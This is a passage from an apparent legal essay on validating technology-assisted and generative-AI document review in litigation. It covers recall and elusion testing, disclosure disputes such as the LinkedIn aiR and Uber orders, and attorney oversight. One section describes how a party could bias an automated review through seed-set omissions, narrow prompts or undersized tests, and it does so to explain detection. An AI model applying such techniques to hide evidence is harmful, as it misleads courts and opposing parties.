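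The plaintiffs won that point, but the order does not go as far as Francis's ruling. It covers "all the documents subject to TAR", which includes the ones Express Scripts had checked but not any that a party removes before TAR begins. The plaintiffs had also asked for reviewers to pause and test once consecutive batches contained 10% or fewer responsive documents. Singh declined to set a stopping point in advance, preferring to decide as the review went along.

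### Whether to test, and what to report

All these disputes assume that a party must test its search at all, and Francis thought it must. He wrote that in a simple case a court might accept an employee's search of a paper file without checking the result, but not a software-assisted search of hundreds of thousands of documents. He held that search terms need testing too, relying in part on *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a 2018 Illinois case about keyword searching. That court had called validation and quality assurance "fundamental principles" of electronic production and supported checking a random sample of the documents that the search terms had not found.

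Testing both TAR and keyword searches also satisfies Judge Peck's demand in *Rio Tinto* that courts not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords. But the court in *City of Rockford* favored an elusion test, which samples the discarded documents for relevant ones, and a review can have a low elusion rate even when its recall is poor.

According to Sidley, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed in 2024 about whether to measure recall or elusion, and how precisely. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' proposal would require reading about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

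Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered each side to take reasonable steps to validate its review, and to disclose its end-to-end recall if the other side reasonably asked for information about its validation. He adopted neither set of numbers. The following March, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued a similar order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a case that visual artists had brought against the makers of AI image generators. The defendants' draft protocol had not covered validation. The court required each party to disclose the percentage of responsive documents "in the collection" that its method identified.

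Disclosing end-to-end recall is better than disclosing an elusion rate alone, because the party has to account for what its search terms missed. But neither judge set a minimum sample size. At the 1.5% prevalence that MSL reportedly estimated, a simple random sample of 385 documents would contain about six responsive ones, far too few for a useful recall figure. Both orders require the parties to discuss how they calculated recall if they still disagree, so a requesting party with a good expert could object to such a sample, but one without an expert might accept the percentage.

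### United's 3.5 million documents

A search can reach very high recall and still cause serious trouble. In March 2018, United Airlines agreed on a TAR protocol with passengers who had accused several large airlines of conspiring to restrain trade. The protocol required recall of at least 75%, and United would aim higher if it could do so "with a reasonable level of precision". The protocol set no minimum for precision.

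United reported its results on April 27, one business day before its production deadline. It estimated 85% recall and 58% precision on the control set, the documents its lawyers had coded to check the software. United also sent counts from a separate validation sample, as the protocol required. The plaintiffs calculated a very different result from those counts, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

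| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Control set, as United first reported it | 85% | 58% |
| Validation sample | 97.4% | 16.7% |

After about two months of exchanges with the plaintiffs, United said that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones matched the validation sample. Only about 600,000 of the more than 3.5 million documents it had produced were responsive.

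If the figures United first reported had been correct, its production would have contained about 900,000 documents, some 520,000 of them responsive. The actual production contained roughly 80,000 more responsive documents and about 2.5 million more irrelevant ones. United argued that the plaintiffs "got what they bargained for" because they had always pressed for high recall. This argument has some merit, since a requesting party that asks only about recall gives its opponent no reason to leave anything out. But the court pointed out that the protocol did mention precision.

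The plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reading about six million documents from three airlines. Delta, another defendant, estimated that 70 people reading three documents a minute would need about 12 weeks. The plaintiffs called Delta's analysis "preposterous". At the rate of the *Lawson* contract lawyers, 26 documents an hour, the review would take more than a year and a half. The plaintiffs had considered running their own TAR on the production but concluded that it was unlikely to remove the millions of irrelevant documents.

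Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended the discovery deadlines by six months, and nobody had to redo the search. She only had to decide whether the plaintiffs could have foreseen the problem, so she did not decide whether 16.7% precision was reasonable.

The validation test worked here because it gave the plaintiffs raw counts as well as percentages, so they could see that something was wrong. The failure was in the control-set report and the schedule. With one business day left, neither side had time to investigate before the documents arrived.

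### Two documents in a sample of 2,397

In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case involving neck fans, Deal Genius searched five people's emails by keyword, without TAR. A January 2023 order, which the court-appointed special master, Philip Favro, had worked out with the parties, required Deal Genius to repeat part of its search. It produced 54 documents that March. It then ran an elusion test, sampling 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had not found or that it had judged irrelevant. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

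O2COOL asked for one more search, which combined two earlier terms with the names of two people. It returned 28 documents, all of which Deal Genius agreed were relevant. O2COOL then proposed a broader search, which matched 18 more documents, or 50 with attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to read them. In July 2023, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro ordered it to do so. He questioned the reliability of the elusion test because none of the 28 documents had appeared in the sample.

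Favro was right to order the review, but this part of his reasoning is weak. A random sample of that size had about an 89% chance of missing all 28 documents. The test also indicated that some relevant documents remained. Favro himself calculated that an elusion rate of 0.08% meant about 530 relevant documents in the null set, which had by then grown to 662,502. When Deal Genius drew its sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true number was about 60 to 1,800, so the discovery of 28 more is consistent with the test result.

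The 0.08% elusion rate did not prove that the search was good. By the test's estimate, Deal Genius had missed about nine relevant documents for each of the 54 it had just produced. Its overall recall was probably better than that suggests, because it had produced others earlier. Favro mentions 2% as an example of an elusion rate that parties might agree to accept, but in this null set, 2% would allow more than 13,000 missed documents.

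He also noticed that the null set contained many emails that should not have been there. For two of the five people, Deal Genius had collected entire mailboxes, 654,627 emails in all, although the order covered only about four years. The mailboxes of two others held about 91,000 emails each. Irrelevant emails lower the elusion rate and also make a sample of fixed size less informative, because fewer relevant documents end up in it.

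O2COOL's knowledge of the case was far more useful than the random sample for finding relevant emails. One well-chosen search returned 28 documents, all relevant, while the random sample of 2,397 contained only two relevant ones. But only the sample could give any idea of how many relevant documents remained, and a judge would need both kinds of evidence to decide whether further searching was worthwhile. Reading 50 documents is a small burden, so Favro did not have to make a difficult decision about cost.

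### Why no court has fixed a minimum recall

Lawyers had argued about how much weight to give the recall figure since at least 2013, when Schieneman and Gricks discussed in an article on Rule 26(g) how recall and other validation statistics could satisfy the duty of reasonable inquiry. Grossman and Cormack replied in 2014 and, as Ahmadia and colleagues summarize it, questioned whether recall was a useful way to judge the success of discovery. The *Broiler Chicken* order, which Grossman signed four years later, is a compromise that requires the parties to calculate recall but does not make the figure alone decisive.

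Both sides could plan for a minimum recall set in advance, like the 75% that Landow promised in 2012. The United production is a good argument against relying on recall alone, since its 97.4% would pass any plausible minimum. Recall also doesn't measure how important the missed documents are.

No court has fixed a minimum recall for discovery in general. Ahmadia and colleagues note that in the *Uber* litigation over sexual assaults on passengers, the court ordered the disclosure of recall and prevalence in 2024 but declined to specify a percentage for either. In the insulin case, the plaintiffs wanted a target of 70% to 80% or higher. Express Scripts said it would aim for at least 70%, but refused to be bound in advance unless the plaintiffs were too. Singh accepted that aim as "sufficiently reasonable at this stage" and left the parties to discuss the final result.

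The law is one reason no minimum recall applies to every case. What counts as a reasonable and proportionate search varies, so a recall that is acceptable in a small contract dispute may be too low in a case about dangerous drugs. Trial courts' decisions also don't bind other courts, so no magistrate judge could set a minimum for everyone.

The other reason is that recall figures from different tests are not comparable. The review in the worked example scored 88% when the party trusted its reviewers' coding and 78% when a lawyer checked it blind. If search terms had first removed 30% of the responsive documents, its end-to-end recall would be about 55%. A court that required "75% recall" would have to specify which documents the figure covers, who codes the sample and how large the sample must be. Otherwise a party could meet the minimum by choosing an easier test.

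Even so, a customary figure has emerged. The parties in the *Diisocyanates* case generally agreed that courts often consider recall of 70% to 80% reasonable. Under the *Joint Progress Report* in the Zelis case, a review is presumptively valid and may stop if estimated recall reaches 70%. Otherwise, the party must review more documents and repeat the test, or negotiate if it cannot reach 70% with reasonable effort. The report also repeats the *Broiler Chicken* language that recall is not decisive, so the other side can still object if the missed documents turn out to be important.

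The Zelis figure covers only the documents that go through TAR, and a party may apply search terms before that. The parties agreed to reconsider the terms if it becomes clear that the terms are missing responsive material, but the protocol does not require anyone to sample the documents the terms exclude. If the terms catch 70% of the responsive documents, a review with 70% recall will find only 49% of all responsive documents, the same result that Francis called unreasonable in 2021.

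## Who may see the test results

Only the responding party has the null set, so only it can sample it and count what the review missed. The requesting party sees the documents it receives and has to guess at the rest. The responding party benefits if a damaging email stays in the null set, so it has little reason to look hard for one or to share a poor test result.

MSL largely avoided this problem in 2012 by agreeing to show its opponents every non-privileged email its lawyers read during training and testing. Many companies don't want to share that much, and some of their opponents have asked judges to make them. Lawyers use the term "discovery on discovery" for demands for information about how the other side searched rather than about the facts in dispute. In the summer of 2026, two magistrate judges in the same California district ruled on such demands within three days of each other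 and reached different results.

### LinkedIn's 204,444 documents

Todd Crowder, Kevin Schulte and Garrick Vance sued LinkedIn in January 2022, alleging that it had monopolized professional social networking and overcharged its Premium subscribers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the plaintiffs claim that LinkedIn offered potential rivals special access to its user data if they agreed not to compete with it. A proposed settlement failed in 2025, and the two sides resumed their dispute over documents.

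The parties already had an interim ESI order, which set rules for searching and producing electronic records. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that they negotiated the order in 2023 and that it did not cover generative AI. Paragraph 5(a) required each party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, but did not require anyone to disclose test results.

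On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its 25 search strings and told them it would use Relativity's aiR on the documents that matched. The plaintiffs asked for more information on May 23. LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

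The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of its 19 custodians, and to make the company disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the software's work. Beeler denied all three requests in an order she signed on June 30, which appeared on the docket the next day.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reproduces much of her reasoning. The plaintiffs had argued that the search strings would "artificially reduce" the number of documents aiR examined. Beeler answered that they had not shown any of the 25 strings to be too narrow, and had not claimed to have objected when they received them. Without the strings, LinkedIn would have to process several terabytes of data, since the files of just two custodians came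 to about 800 gigabytes. She ordered both sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree on changes. ComplexDiscovery had seen no further order by early August.

Beeler's burden argument is a good answer to the demand to run aiR on everything. Randomly sampling the documents that the search strings excluded would probably have been a much cheaper way to test the strings, but the plaintiffs did not include this in their three requests.

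She refused to order disclosure of the test results because LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs more than paragraph 5(a) required and they had not shown a specific deficiency in its production. The only problem they had identified was that aiR was reviewing 204,444 documents, and she did not think the number alone justified investigating LinkedIn's methods.

The plaintiffs did not challenge LinkedIn's plan to let a language model make the final review decisions, and Beeler allowed it without having to decide whether the practice was reliable enough. In DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), Andrew Peck, now retired from the bench, and his colleague Reema Holz call her order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role, but note that neither the plaintiffs nor the court had questioned its use.

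### What counts as a specific deficiency

Beeler took the specific-deficiency test from *Taylor v. Google*, a December 2024 decision in the same district that did not involve review software. As the lawyer Michael Berman (2024) explains, the plaintiffs wanted to know whether Google had preserved its employees' chat messages and when it had told them to keep documents for the lawsuit. In another case, Google employees had deliberately turned off their chat history.

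The court in *Taylor* held that discovery on discovery is rarely relevant to the merits or proportional to the needs of a case. A party can get it by showing a specific deficiency in the other side's production, but "mere speculation" is not enough. The plaintiffs had questioned Google employees under oath without asking whether they had used unsaved chats to discuss relevant subjects. One engineer said he had discussed a relevant topic by chat, but nobody asked him what the messages contained. The same district had also applied the test to document preservation in *Rodriguez et al v. Google LLC et al*, where it refused to make Google provide a witness on the subject.

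The test makes sense in a case like *Taylor*, because a witness can remember writing a message and the plaintiffs had a chance to ask. It is harder to apply to LinkedIn's review, because no person had read most of the documents that aiR rejected. The plaintiffs would need evidence of missed documents to get the elusion estimate, which was itself the most direct evidence of them. ComplexDiscovery makes the same point.

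ComplexDiscovery suggests three other ways to find a gap: comparing a production with documents from other sources, looking for people whose files are missing, and checking for breaks in email conversations. For example, a company that negotiated with LinkedIn over access to user data should have its own copies of the emails they exchanged. But outsiders usually have no copies of purely internal emails, which may matter most in an antitrust case.

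The burden of disclosure also seems less important here than for the plaintiffs' other requests. LinkedIn had already said people would check samples of aiR's decisions, so reporting how many mistakes they found should have taken little extra work. Beeler's first reason was more persuasive, because the parties had agreed on what each had to disclose and the plaintiffs were now asking for more.

### An agreed order in the same district

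On July 7, a week after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered a much more demanding one in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists what a party using AI must disclose, including the model and its version, any culling before the AI review, the types of documents the AI can't handle, and every prompt. If the party later changes a prompt, it has three business days to show the other side exactly what it changed.

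The party must also sample about 2,400 of the documents that the AI rejected, enough for 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect no more than 3% of the rejected documents to be relevant, a measure called elusion, but a review that found only 35% of the relevant documents could meet that limit. According to Minerva26, a party that applies both search terms and AI must compare the results with and without the combination and let its opponent sample the excluded documents.

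Minerva26 presents the two orders as evidence that judges in the district disagree about whether generative AI is a form of TAR or needs its own rules. It dates Beeler's order to the week after Illman's, though the same article gives June 30 as the date Beeler signed. Minerva26 had discussed *Cerebras* on its blog first, which may explain the mistake. Beeler could not have been reacting to Illman's order, because Illman had not yet signed it.

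A more important reason *Cerebras* is weak evidence of a split is that the parties had negotiated the protocol themselves. Illman approved their agreement and did not have to decide whether one side could demand the other's prompts over an objection. Minerva26's practical advice still holds. A party that wants test results should negotiate for them at the start of the case, because a judge may not order the other side to share them later.

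### What judges ordered when the parties disagreed

Cases where one side resisted disclosure provide better evidence of disagreement. Passengers who accused Uber of failing to prevent sexual assaults wanted detailed rules for testing its review, and Uber objected to many of them. The Northern District of California sided mostly with the passengers on testing in *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), which required Uber to disclose its recall and prevalence and the numbers it used to calculate them.

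The order also lets the passengers' reviewers read the non-privileged documents in the validation sample without knowing how Uber coded them. They record any disagreements in a log, try to settle them with Uber, and take the rest to the court. Uber had called this excessive transparency, but the passengers' review guards against Uber's lawyers making the same mistakes in testing as in training.

The passengers wanted to discuss further searches if recall was below 80%. The court allowed this but, as in *Broiler Chicken*, did not treat the figure as decisive. Uber also had to test its whole search, including the search terms. The court based this requirement on Uber's duty under Rule 26(g) "to certify complete production." Peck reads the rule as imposing no such duty for answers to document requests, but the duty to make a reasonable inquiry could support the same test.

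The passengers wanted a say in how Uber's lawyers coded an initial set of training documents, but the court agreed with Uber's expert, Maura Grossman, that continuous active learning did not need such a set. The court also let Uber use search terms before TAR, but refused to include Sedona Principle 6, which gives deference to responding parties, in the protocol.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson did roughly the reverse on July 2, 2026, in another case against Uber, when he let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) see the training documents but refused to change the recall target. The FTC accuses Uber of enrolling consumers in a paid subscription without their consent. In March, the FTC complained that Uber had produced only 72 documents, according to Atkins (2026) in *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight*. In June, a magistrate judge said that Uber had been in "nonstop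 violation" of a deadline for producing data, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*.

eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes the dispute before Hixson. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said it was 25% finished. The FTC calculated that the full production would be about 72,000 documents, which it called "shockingly low". Uber said its estimate had left out messages from the workplace chat service Slack and that the total would probably be about 156,000.

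Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of the documents as responsive. Uber thought the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were defining responsiveness too narrowly. "There is no real way to answer that question without data," Hixson wrote. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive in the initial seed set. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because Uber's production deadline was 11 days away.

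A sample of 300 documents that reviewers rejected can reveal a serious problem. Suppose Uber's reviewers marked 10% of the seed set as responsive, all correctly, but 5% of the documents they rejected were also responsive. They would have recognized only about 69% of the responsive documents, and the sample would contain about 15 of the ones they missed. If the FTC instead found no mistakes in the sample, it could be 95% confident that the reviewers had recognized at least about 92% of the responsive documents. Either way, the sample would measure only the reviewers' decisions, not how well the software applied them to the rest of the collection.

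Hixson relied on *Winfield v. City of New York*, a 2017 case about alleged discrimination in an affordable-housing program. The plaintiffs complained that the city had trained its software badly. The judge reviewed the process privately and disagreed, but still ordered the city to give them a sample of 300 documents. In *Valsartan*, the drug case in which Teva switched to TAR midway, the court let the plaintiffs examine 5,000 non-responsive documents.

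| Order | Did the parties disagree? | Stage of the case | What the requesting party could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In re Uber*, March 2024 | Yes | Writing the protocol | Recall, prevalence, raw counts and the non-privileged validation documents |
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, June 30, 2026 | Yes | After the protocol | No test results |
| *FTC v. Uber*, July 2, 2026 | Yes | During production | 300 rejected training documents |
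| *James v. Cerebras*, July 7, 2026 | No | Writing the protocol | Prompts and null-set test results |

Timing explains part of the pattern. When the parties are still writing a protocol, a judge has to choose some wording and can include a disclosure requirement without finding wrongdoing. Illman himself had ordered each side in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* to disclose its end-to-end recall if the other reasonably asked. The Northern District of California's *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025) quotes an earlier ruling that a protocol "has to be specific or it doesn't mean anything." Beeler, by contrast, was applying a protocol that the parties had already agreed on and that was not specific about testing.

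In *Schulte*, the LinkedIn plaintiffs relied on the number of documents under review. In *FTC v. Uber*, the FTC relied mainly on a low projected production and a low responsiveness rate. None of these figures proved that documents were missing. Hixson treated the uncertainty as a reason to order a sample, while Beeler expected the plaintiffs to show a deficiency first. Timing does not explain the different rulings. The FTC had more evidence and a history of trouble with Uber, but the two judges also seem to have disagreed about which side should bear the uncertainty. Judges had disagreed about this for years. Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* in 2015 that decisions were "split" where the parties did not agree to transparency, and the judge in *Winfield* made the same observation two years later.

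### Prompts, documents and numbers

Responding parties often object that disclosure would reveal attorney work product. The objection is strongest for prompts. A detailed prompt may show which people and events the lawyers consider important. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts to the instructions that lawyers write for human reviewers, which courts generally protect. It advises lawyers to label prompts as work product and to be careful about describing them to anyone. eDiscovery Today found it surprising that the *Cerebras* parties had agreed to exchange their prompts.

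In another 2026 case, a federal court in Connecticut ordered the Conservation Law Foundation to disclose an expert witness's prompts in its lawsuit against Shell, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used generative AI to find relevant documents in the defendants' productions. The court later suspended the order while it considered an objection. Even if the order is upheld, it won't settle whether lawyers must disclose their own prompts, because the court treated Oreskes's prompts as part of the method behind her opinions.

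Work product is a weaker reason to withhold rejected documents from the other side. In *FTC v. Uber*, Hixson reasoned that if rejected training documents revealed the lawyers' thinking, then the responsive ones would too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. The comparison is imperfect, because a party must produce responsive documents whatever they reveal but has no general duty to produce irrelevant ones. Still, a random sample reveals much less about legal strategy than documents the lawyers chose by hand, and a recall figure such as 82% reveals even less.

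The explanations that aiR generates are a harder case. Berman and colleagues report that it gives a rationale for each decision and also a "consideration", which is an argument against that decision. A requesting party would certainly want to see any good reasons a company's own software had listed for thinking a rejected email was responsive. No lawyer wrote that text, but the software generated it in response to a lawyer's instructions. Berman and colleagues think it remains open whether courts will order parties to disclose it.

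Some defense lawyers also complain that plaintiffs demand transparency to drive up costs and obtain confidential information. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes *Schulte* as applying the principle that a responding party usually knows best how to search its own data. *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (2026), by Davies, Wenzel and Guruli of WilmerHale, calls Beeler's order "welcome guidance". Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) emphasizes that she held AI to the same standards of reasonableness and proportionality as any other method.

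Courts can require test results for every search method, so treating methods equally doesn't justify keeping the results secret. A court can also let a company choose how to search without trusting it to judge whether the search worked. Whether disclosure costs too much depends on what the other side wants. Arguing over every coding decision could easily cost more than the review saved, but a one-page table of sample counts would cost very little if the company had already done the test.

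Government investigators often ask for more than private plaintiffs get. Holland & Knight (2026) report that prosecutors frequently demand details of TAR protocols and ask probing questions about companies' AI methods. Sometimes they insist that a company run generative AI before it narrows the documents with search terms, which Beeler refused to order. The firm objects that companies use AI to make discovery cheaper, not to expand it, and that collecting and storing large amounts of data is still expensive. That is a reasonable objection to a larger search, but not to questions about how well the search worked. Companies may also find it harder to refuse a prosecutor than a private plaintiff, even without a court order.

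### How a party could bias a review

Test results matter more if the responding party might be dishonest, or careless in its own favor. Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, worried that automated discovery "might breed more abuse, and prove less amenable to oversight" than human reading. They thought a trick deep in the software could escape notice, especially if the other side had little technical expertise. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, tried to identify such tricks by borrowing the approach of security researchers, who study the worst that could happen to a system.

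The examples are based on a real case that did not involve TAR. Qualcomm had sued Broadcom for infringing a patent, and Broadcom answered that Qualcomm had given up its rights by taking part in an industry standards group, the Joint Video Team (JVT). Qualcomm denied taking part. During the trial, it emerged that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails sent from the group's mailing list to a Qualcomm employee. Later searches found thousands more relevant documents.

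A lawyer using TAR could hide such emails by leaving everything from the JVT mailing list out of the seed set. The software would then have no examples from the list to learn from and might reject all of it. Guha and colleagues say continuous active learning is less vulnerable to this, but not immune. Checking the training documents for wrong labels would not reveal the omission, because every label could be correct. The other side would have to know how the lawyer chose the seed set, or ask the lawyer to search the null set for "JVT".

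A random sample would probably not catch it either. If the 21 emails were in a null set of a million documents, a sample of 2,400 would have about a 5% chance of containing any of them. But if the review had missed 5,000 relevant documents, the same sample would contain about 12 of them, which should make an opponent suspicious.

Wrong training labels are easier to detect because an opponent may notice them in a sample of rejected training documents, like the one Hixson ordered. LinkedIn's review had no training documents to sample, so its opponents would have needed to see the prompt or some of the documents aiR rejected.

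A narrow definition of responsiveness can have the same effect as a wrong label. Suppose a prompt defines an email as responsive only if it states that the Dayton plant will close. A language model following that prompt could reject the email saying that the board "wants Dayton dark by June". A lawyer using the same definition to check the sample would also reject it, and the company could report high recall. Reading the prompt might expose the problem. Blind review by the other side, as in the *In re Uber* order, might also expose it, because the other side's reviewers would not have to accept the company's definition.

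Guha and colleagues also warn about using one model for several document requests. Suppose 9,500 of a company's responsive documents concern routine pricing and 500 concern a secret meeting with a competitor. If the review finds 90% of the pricing documents and 10% of the others, its overall recall is 86%, although it has missed 450 of the 500 documents about the meeting. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Measuring recall separately for each request would reveal the gap, provided the sample for each one is large enough.

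A party can also bias the test itself by leaving out the documents that its search terms excluded, drawing too small a sample, or reporting only a percentage. The raw counts that the court required in *In re Uber* help with the last problem, as they did when United misreported its precision.

Other methods would take more technical skill. Someone could add spelling mistakes to documents, or convert scanned pages to text with outdated software, so that a classifier misses important words. Companies and law firms that handle many lawsuits could also learn from old cases which software performs badly on which documents, and choose accordingly. Guha and colleagues suggest addressing the first problem with software that can handle misspellings, and the second with tests on public document collections.

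Proving that any of this was deliberate would be very difficult. Courts have punished parties for deleting thousands of emails or altering a photograph, acts that are hard to explain as accidents, but a wrong label looks like the ordinary mistakes that honest reviewers often make. The software may also repeat the mistake across millions of documents, with fewer people in a position to notice than in a manual review. Lawyers who conceal evidence still risk sanctions and professional discipline. Guha and colleagues think these risks, together with an opponent's ability to investigate, make abuse of TAR "possible but preventable", but they did not measure how often it happens.

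For that reason, they favor better measurements over more access to the training process. They think opponents probably don't need to see non-responsive training documents if the software is good and the metrics are proper, including separate figures for different groups of documents. This would protect lawyers' training decisions and still give the other side something useful to check. But the requesting party would have to receive the measurements, and Beeler declined to order that in *Schulte*. Someone other than the responding party's lawyers would also have to check the coding behind them, as the passengers' reviewers can under the *In re Uber* order.

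## What institutions gave up and what they kept

Courts gave up the expectation that a person would read a document before a party rejected it when they accepted TAR. That expectation was already weak, since keyword searches left most documents unread and human reviewers missed many of the responsive documents they opened. Most other protections stayed in place. Lawyers still check for privileged documents, both sides read whatever they use as evidence, a named lawyer signs the response, and the requesting party can complain to a judge.

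### What people still read and sign

Parties kept privilege review because they can't make an opponent forget a privileged document they produced by mistake. No federal rule requires a person to do this review, though, and software has begun to take it over. According to Minerva26, the aiR product that LinkedIn used can make decisions about privilege as well as responsiveness.

The documents that matter most at trial get the closest reading. A lawyer who wants to show an email to a jury has to know what it says, and the lawyer on the other side will look for an answer to it. This close reading doesn't recover an email that the software wrongly rejected, because the lawyers who would want it don't know it exists.

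TAR has slightly changed what a lawyer's signature means. After a manual review, the senior lawyer who signed had usually read few of the documents and relied on junior lawyers' work. After TAR, that lawyer relies partly on a test result. Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, infers from Rule 26(g) that lawyers should understand the software before they certify its results, but the American Bar Association's model rules call only for them to understand "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". A lawyer who confuses elusion with recall could sign in good faith for a search that found only a third of the responsive documents.

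Parties also have a duty to preserve the rejected documents, so a judge who learns that a search went wrong can order another one. Most sorting mistakes can therefore be corrected until the case ends, but someone has to notice them first, and only the responding party can examine the rejected documents.

Reading also taught lawyers about their cases, which recall doesn't measure. Endo quotes a partner at a large law firm who asked in 2013 what would replace the "function of learning from the documents". The worry is weaker for the first pass through a huge collection, which firms had long left to contract lawyers. Software that puts the important documents first may teach a senior lawyer more in a day than an unsorted pile would. But someone reading emails to find those about prices may notice that employees keep asking each other to delete messages. Software trained to find pricing documents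 probably won't flag those requests, and if nobody requested such emails in discovery, they won't count as misses in a test.

### Whether first-level review is legal work

In July 2015, a federal appeals court in New York considered whether the people doing this reading were practicing law. David Lola, a contract lawyer, had reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden, Arps and sued for overtime pay. Federal law does not require overtime pay for people practicing law, and the trial court dismissed his case on that ground. The appeals court revived it. Both sides had agreed at oral argument that a reviewer who "undertakes tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practicing law, and the judges thought Lola's complaint described such work.

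Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* reproduces the passage, but its headline goes too far. As the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2015) explains, the judges had to accept Lola's account as true at that stage, and they applied North Carolina law. They did not decide what he had done, or whether document review in general is legal work.

If the machine comparison were a general test, the practice of law would shrink whenever software improved, which would be an odd result. In 2015, few people would have expected a machine to write out the arguments for and against calling an email responsive, as language models now do. It makes more sense to ask who is responsible for the work. Endo notes that firms may outsource document review as long as licensed lawyers oversee it, and suggests that predictive coding might fit the same arrangement. To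 oversee either kind of review, lawyers must be able to tell when it has been done badly.

### Professional judgment and explanation

The law professor Dana Remus doubted that lawyers could do this. According to Endo, she argued in 2014 that predictive coding needs technicians, who may play the main part in a review, and that a lawyer who doesn't understand the process can't supervise them. She also opposed *Daubert* hearings on the software. She argued that vendors would end up testifying about their own products, because nobody had broad comparative data, and that technology experts would gain even more control over the subject.

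Remus also distrusted the judges' enthusiasm for cooperation. They were giving up on complete productions and at the same time asking lawyers to share more with their opponents. She thought this could undermine a system in which lawyers are supposed to fight for their own clients.

Some of the criticism has held up. MSL's side admitted that there was "no science" to the 5% in its stopping rule, and vendors still produce or distribute much of the evidence on language models. But a lawyer can check a classifier's results without understanding its mathematics. Under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, a lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents without knowing how anyone coded them before, applying professional judgment to a small number of documents instead of delegating it across millions.

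Endo's own objection would remain even with better sampling. He wants legal procedure to be accurate and affordable, but also to let people take part in their own cases. Sampling can show whether a search was accurate and worth its cost, but not why the software rejected a particular email. Endo argues that without explanations in ordinary terms, a litigant can only wait for the outcome. He cites studies in which people were more satisfied with legal decisions when they thought the procedure was fair, even if a procedure with less participation might have been cheaper or more accurate.

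His example is an employee who sues a multinational company for discrimination. Three supervisors who each send or receive a hundred emails a day will have more than 100,000 between them after a year, so even a small claim may involve predictive coding. The employee probably can't pay an expert to question the company's method, as the parties in the early cases generally could. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs were seeking more than $100 million, and each of the mining companies in *Rio Tinto* had a market value above $25 billion.

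Endo wants judges to weigh explanation openly against accuracy and cost rather than always put it first. He acknowledges that predictive coding can help poorer plaintiffs by making a small case affordable and sparing them from guessing keywords.

The usual defense of TAR, that manual review was unreliable too, is a good answer to the charge of inaccuracy, but Endo's complaint is about understanding. A better reply is that manual review gave the requesting party no explanations either. When a contract lawyer marked an email "not responsive," the other side saw neither the email nor the reason. Endo is right that something was lost, since anyone can picture a lawyer reading an email and ask sensible questions about it without hiring an expert. But he compares TAR with a more open process than most requesting parties ever had.

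Language models now write the explanations that Endo found missing. Their rationales may not describe how they reached a decision, but a plaintiff who saw them could at least understand and dispute them. However, the responding party keeps them. In 2018, Endo thought courts generally allowed parties to ask how the other side had searched, but in 2026 LinkedIn's opponents could not get even an error rate. A judge who shared Endo's concern could order a party to hand over the rejected documents in a validation sample, along with the model's rationales for rejecting them.

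### Where the law still demands reading or records

Starting January 1, 2027, California will require lawyers to check every citation in a court filing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 574, on September 30, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), a filing may not contain any citation that a lawyer responsible for it "has not personally verified", and the rule appears to apply whether or not AI supplied the citation.

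The new law's wording draws on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in which a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations. The court wrote that the lawyer responsible for a filing must have "personally read and verified" every citation in it. The law omits "read", and courts have yet to decide what personal verification involves.

Sampling would be a poor substitute for checking every citation in a brief. If a brief has 40 citations and two are fake, a lawyer who checks ten at random will miss both about 56% of the time. Checking all 40 is practical, unlike reading three million emails. Each citation is also the lawyer's own statement to the judge, so a fake one is a false statement even if all the others are real.

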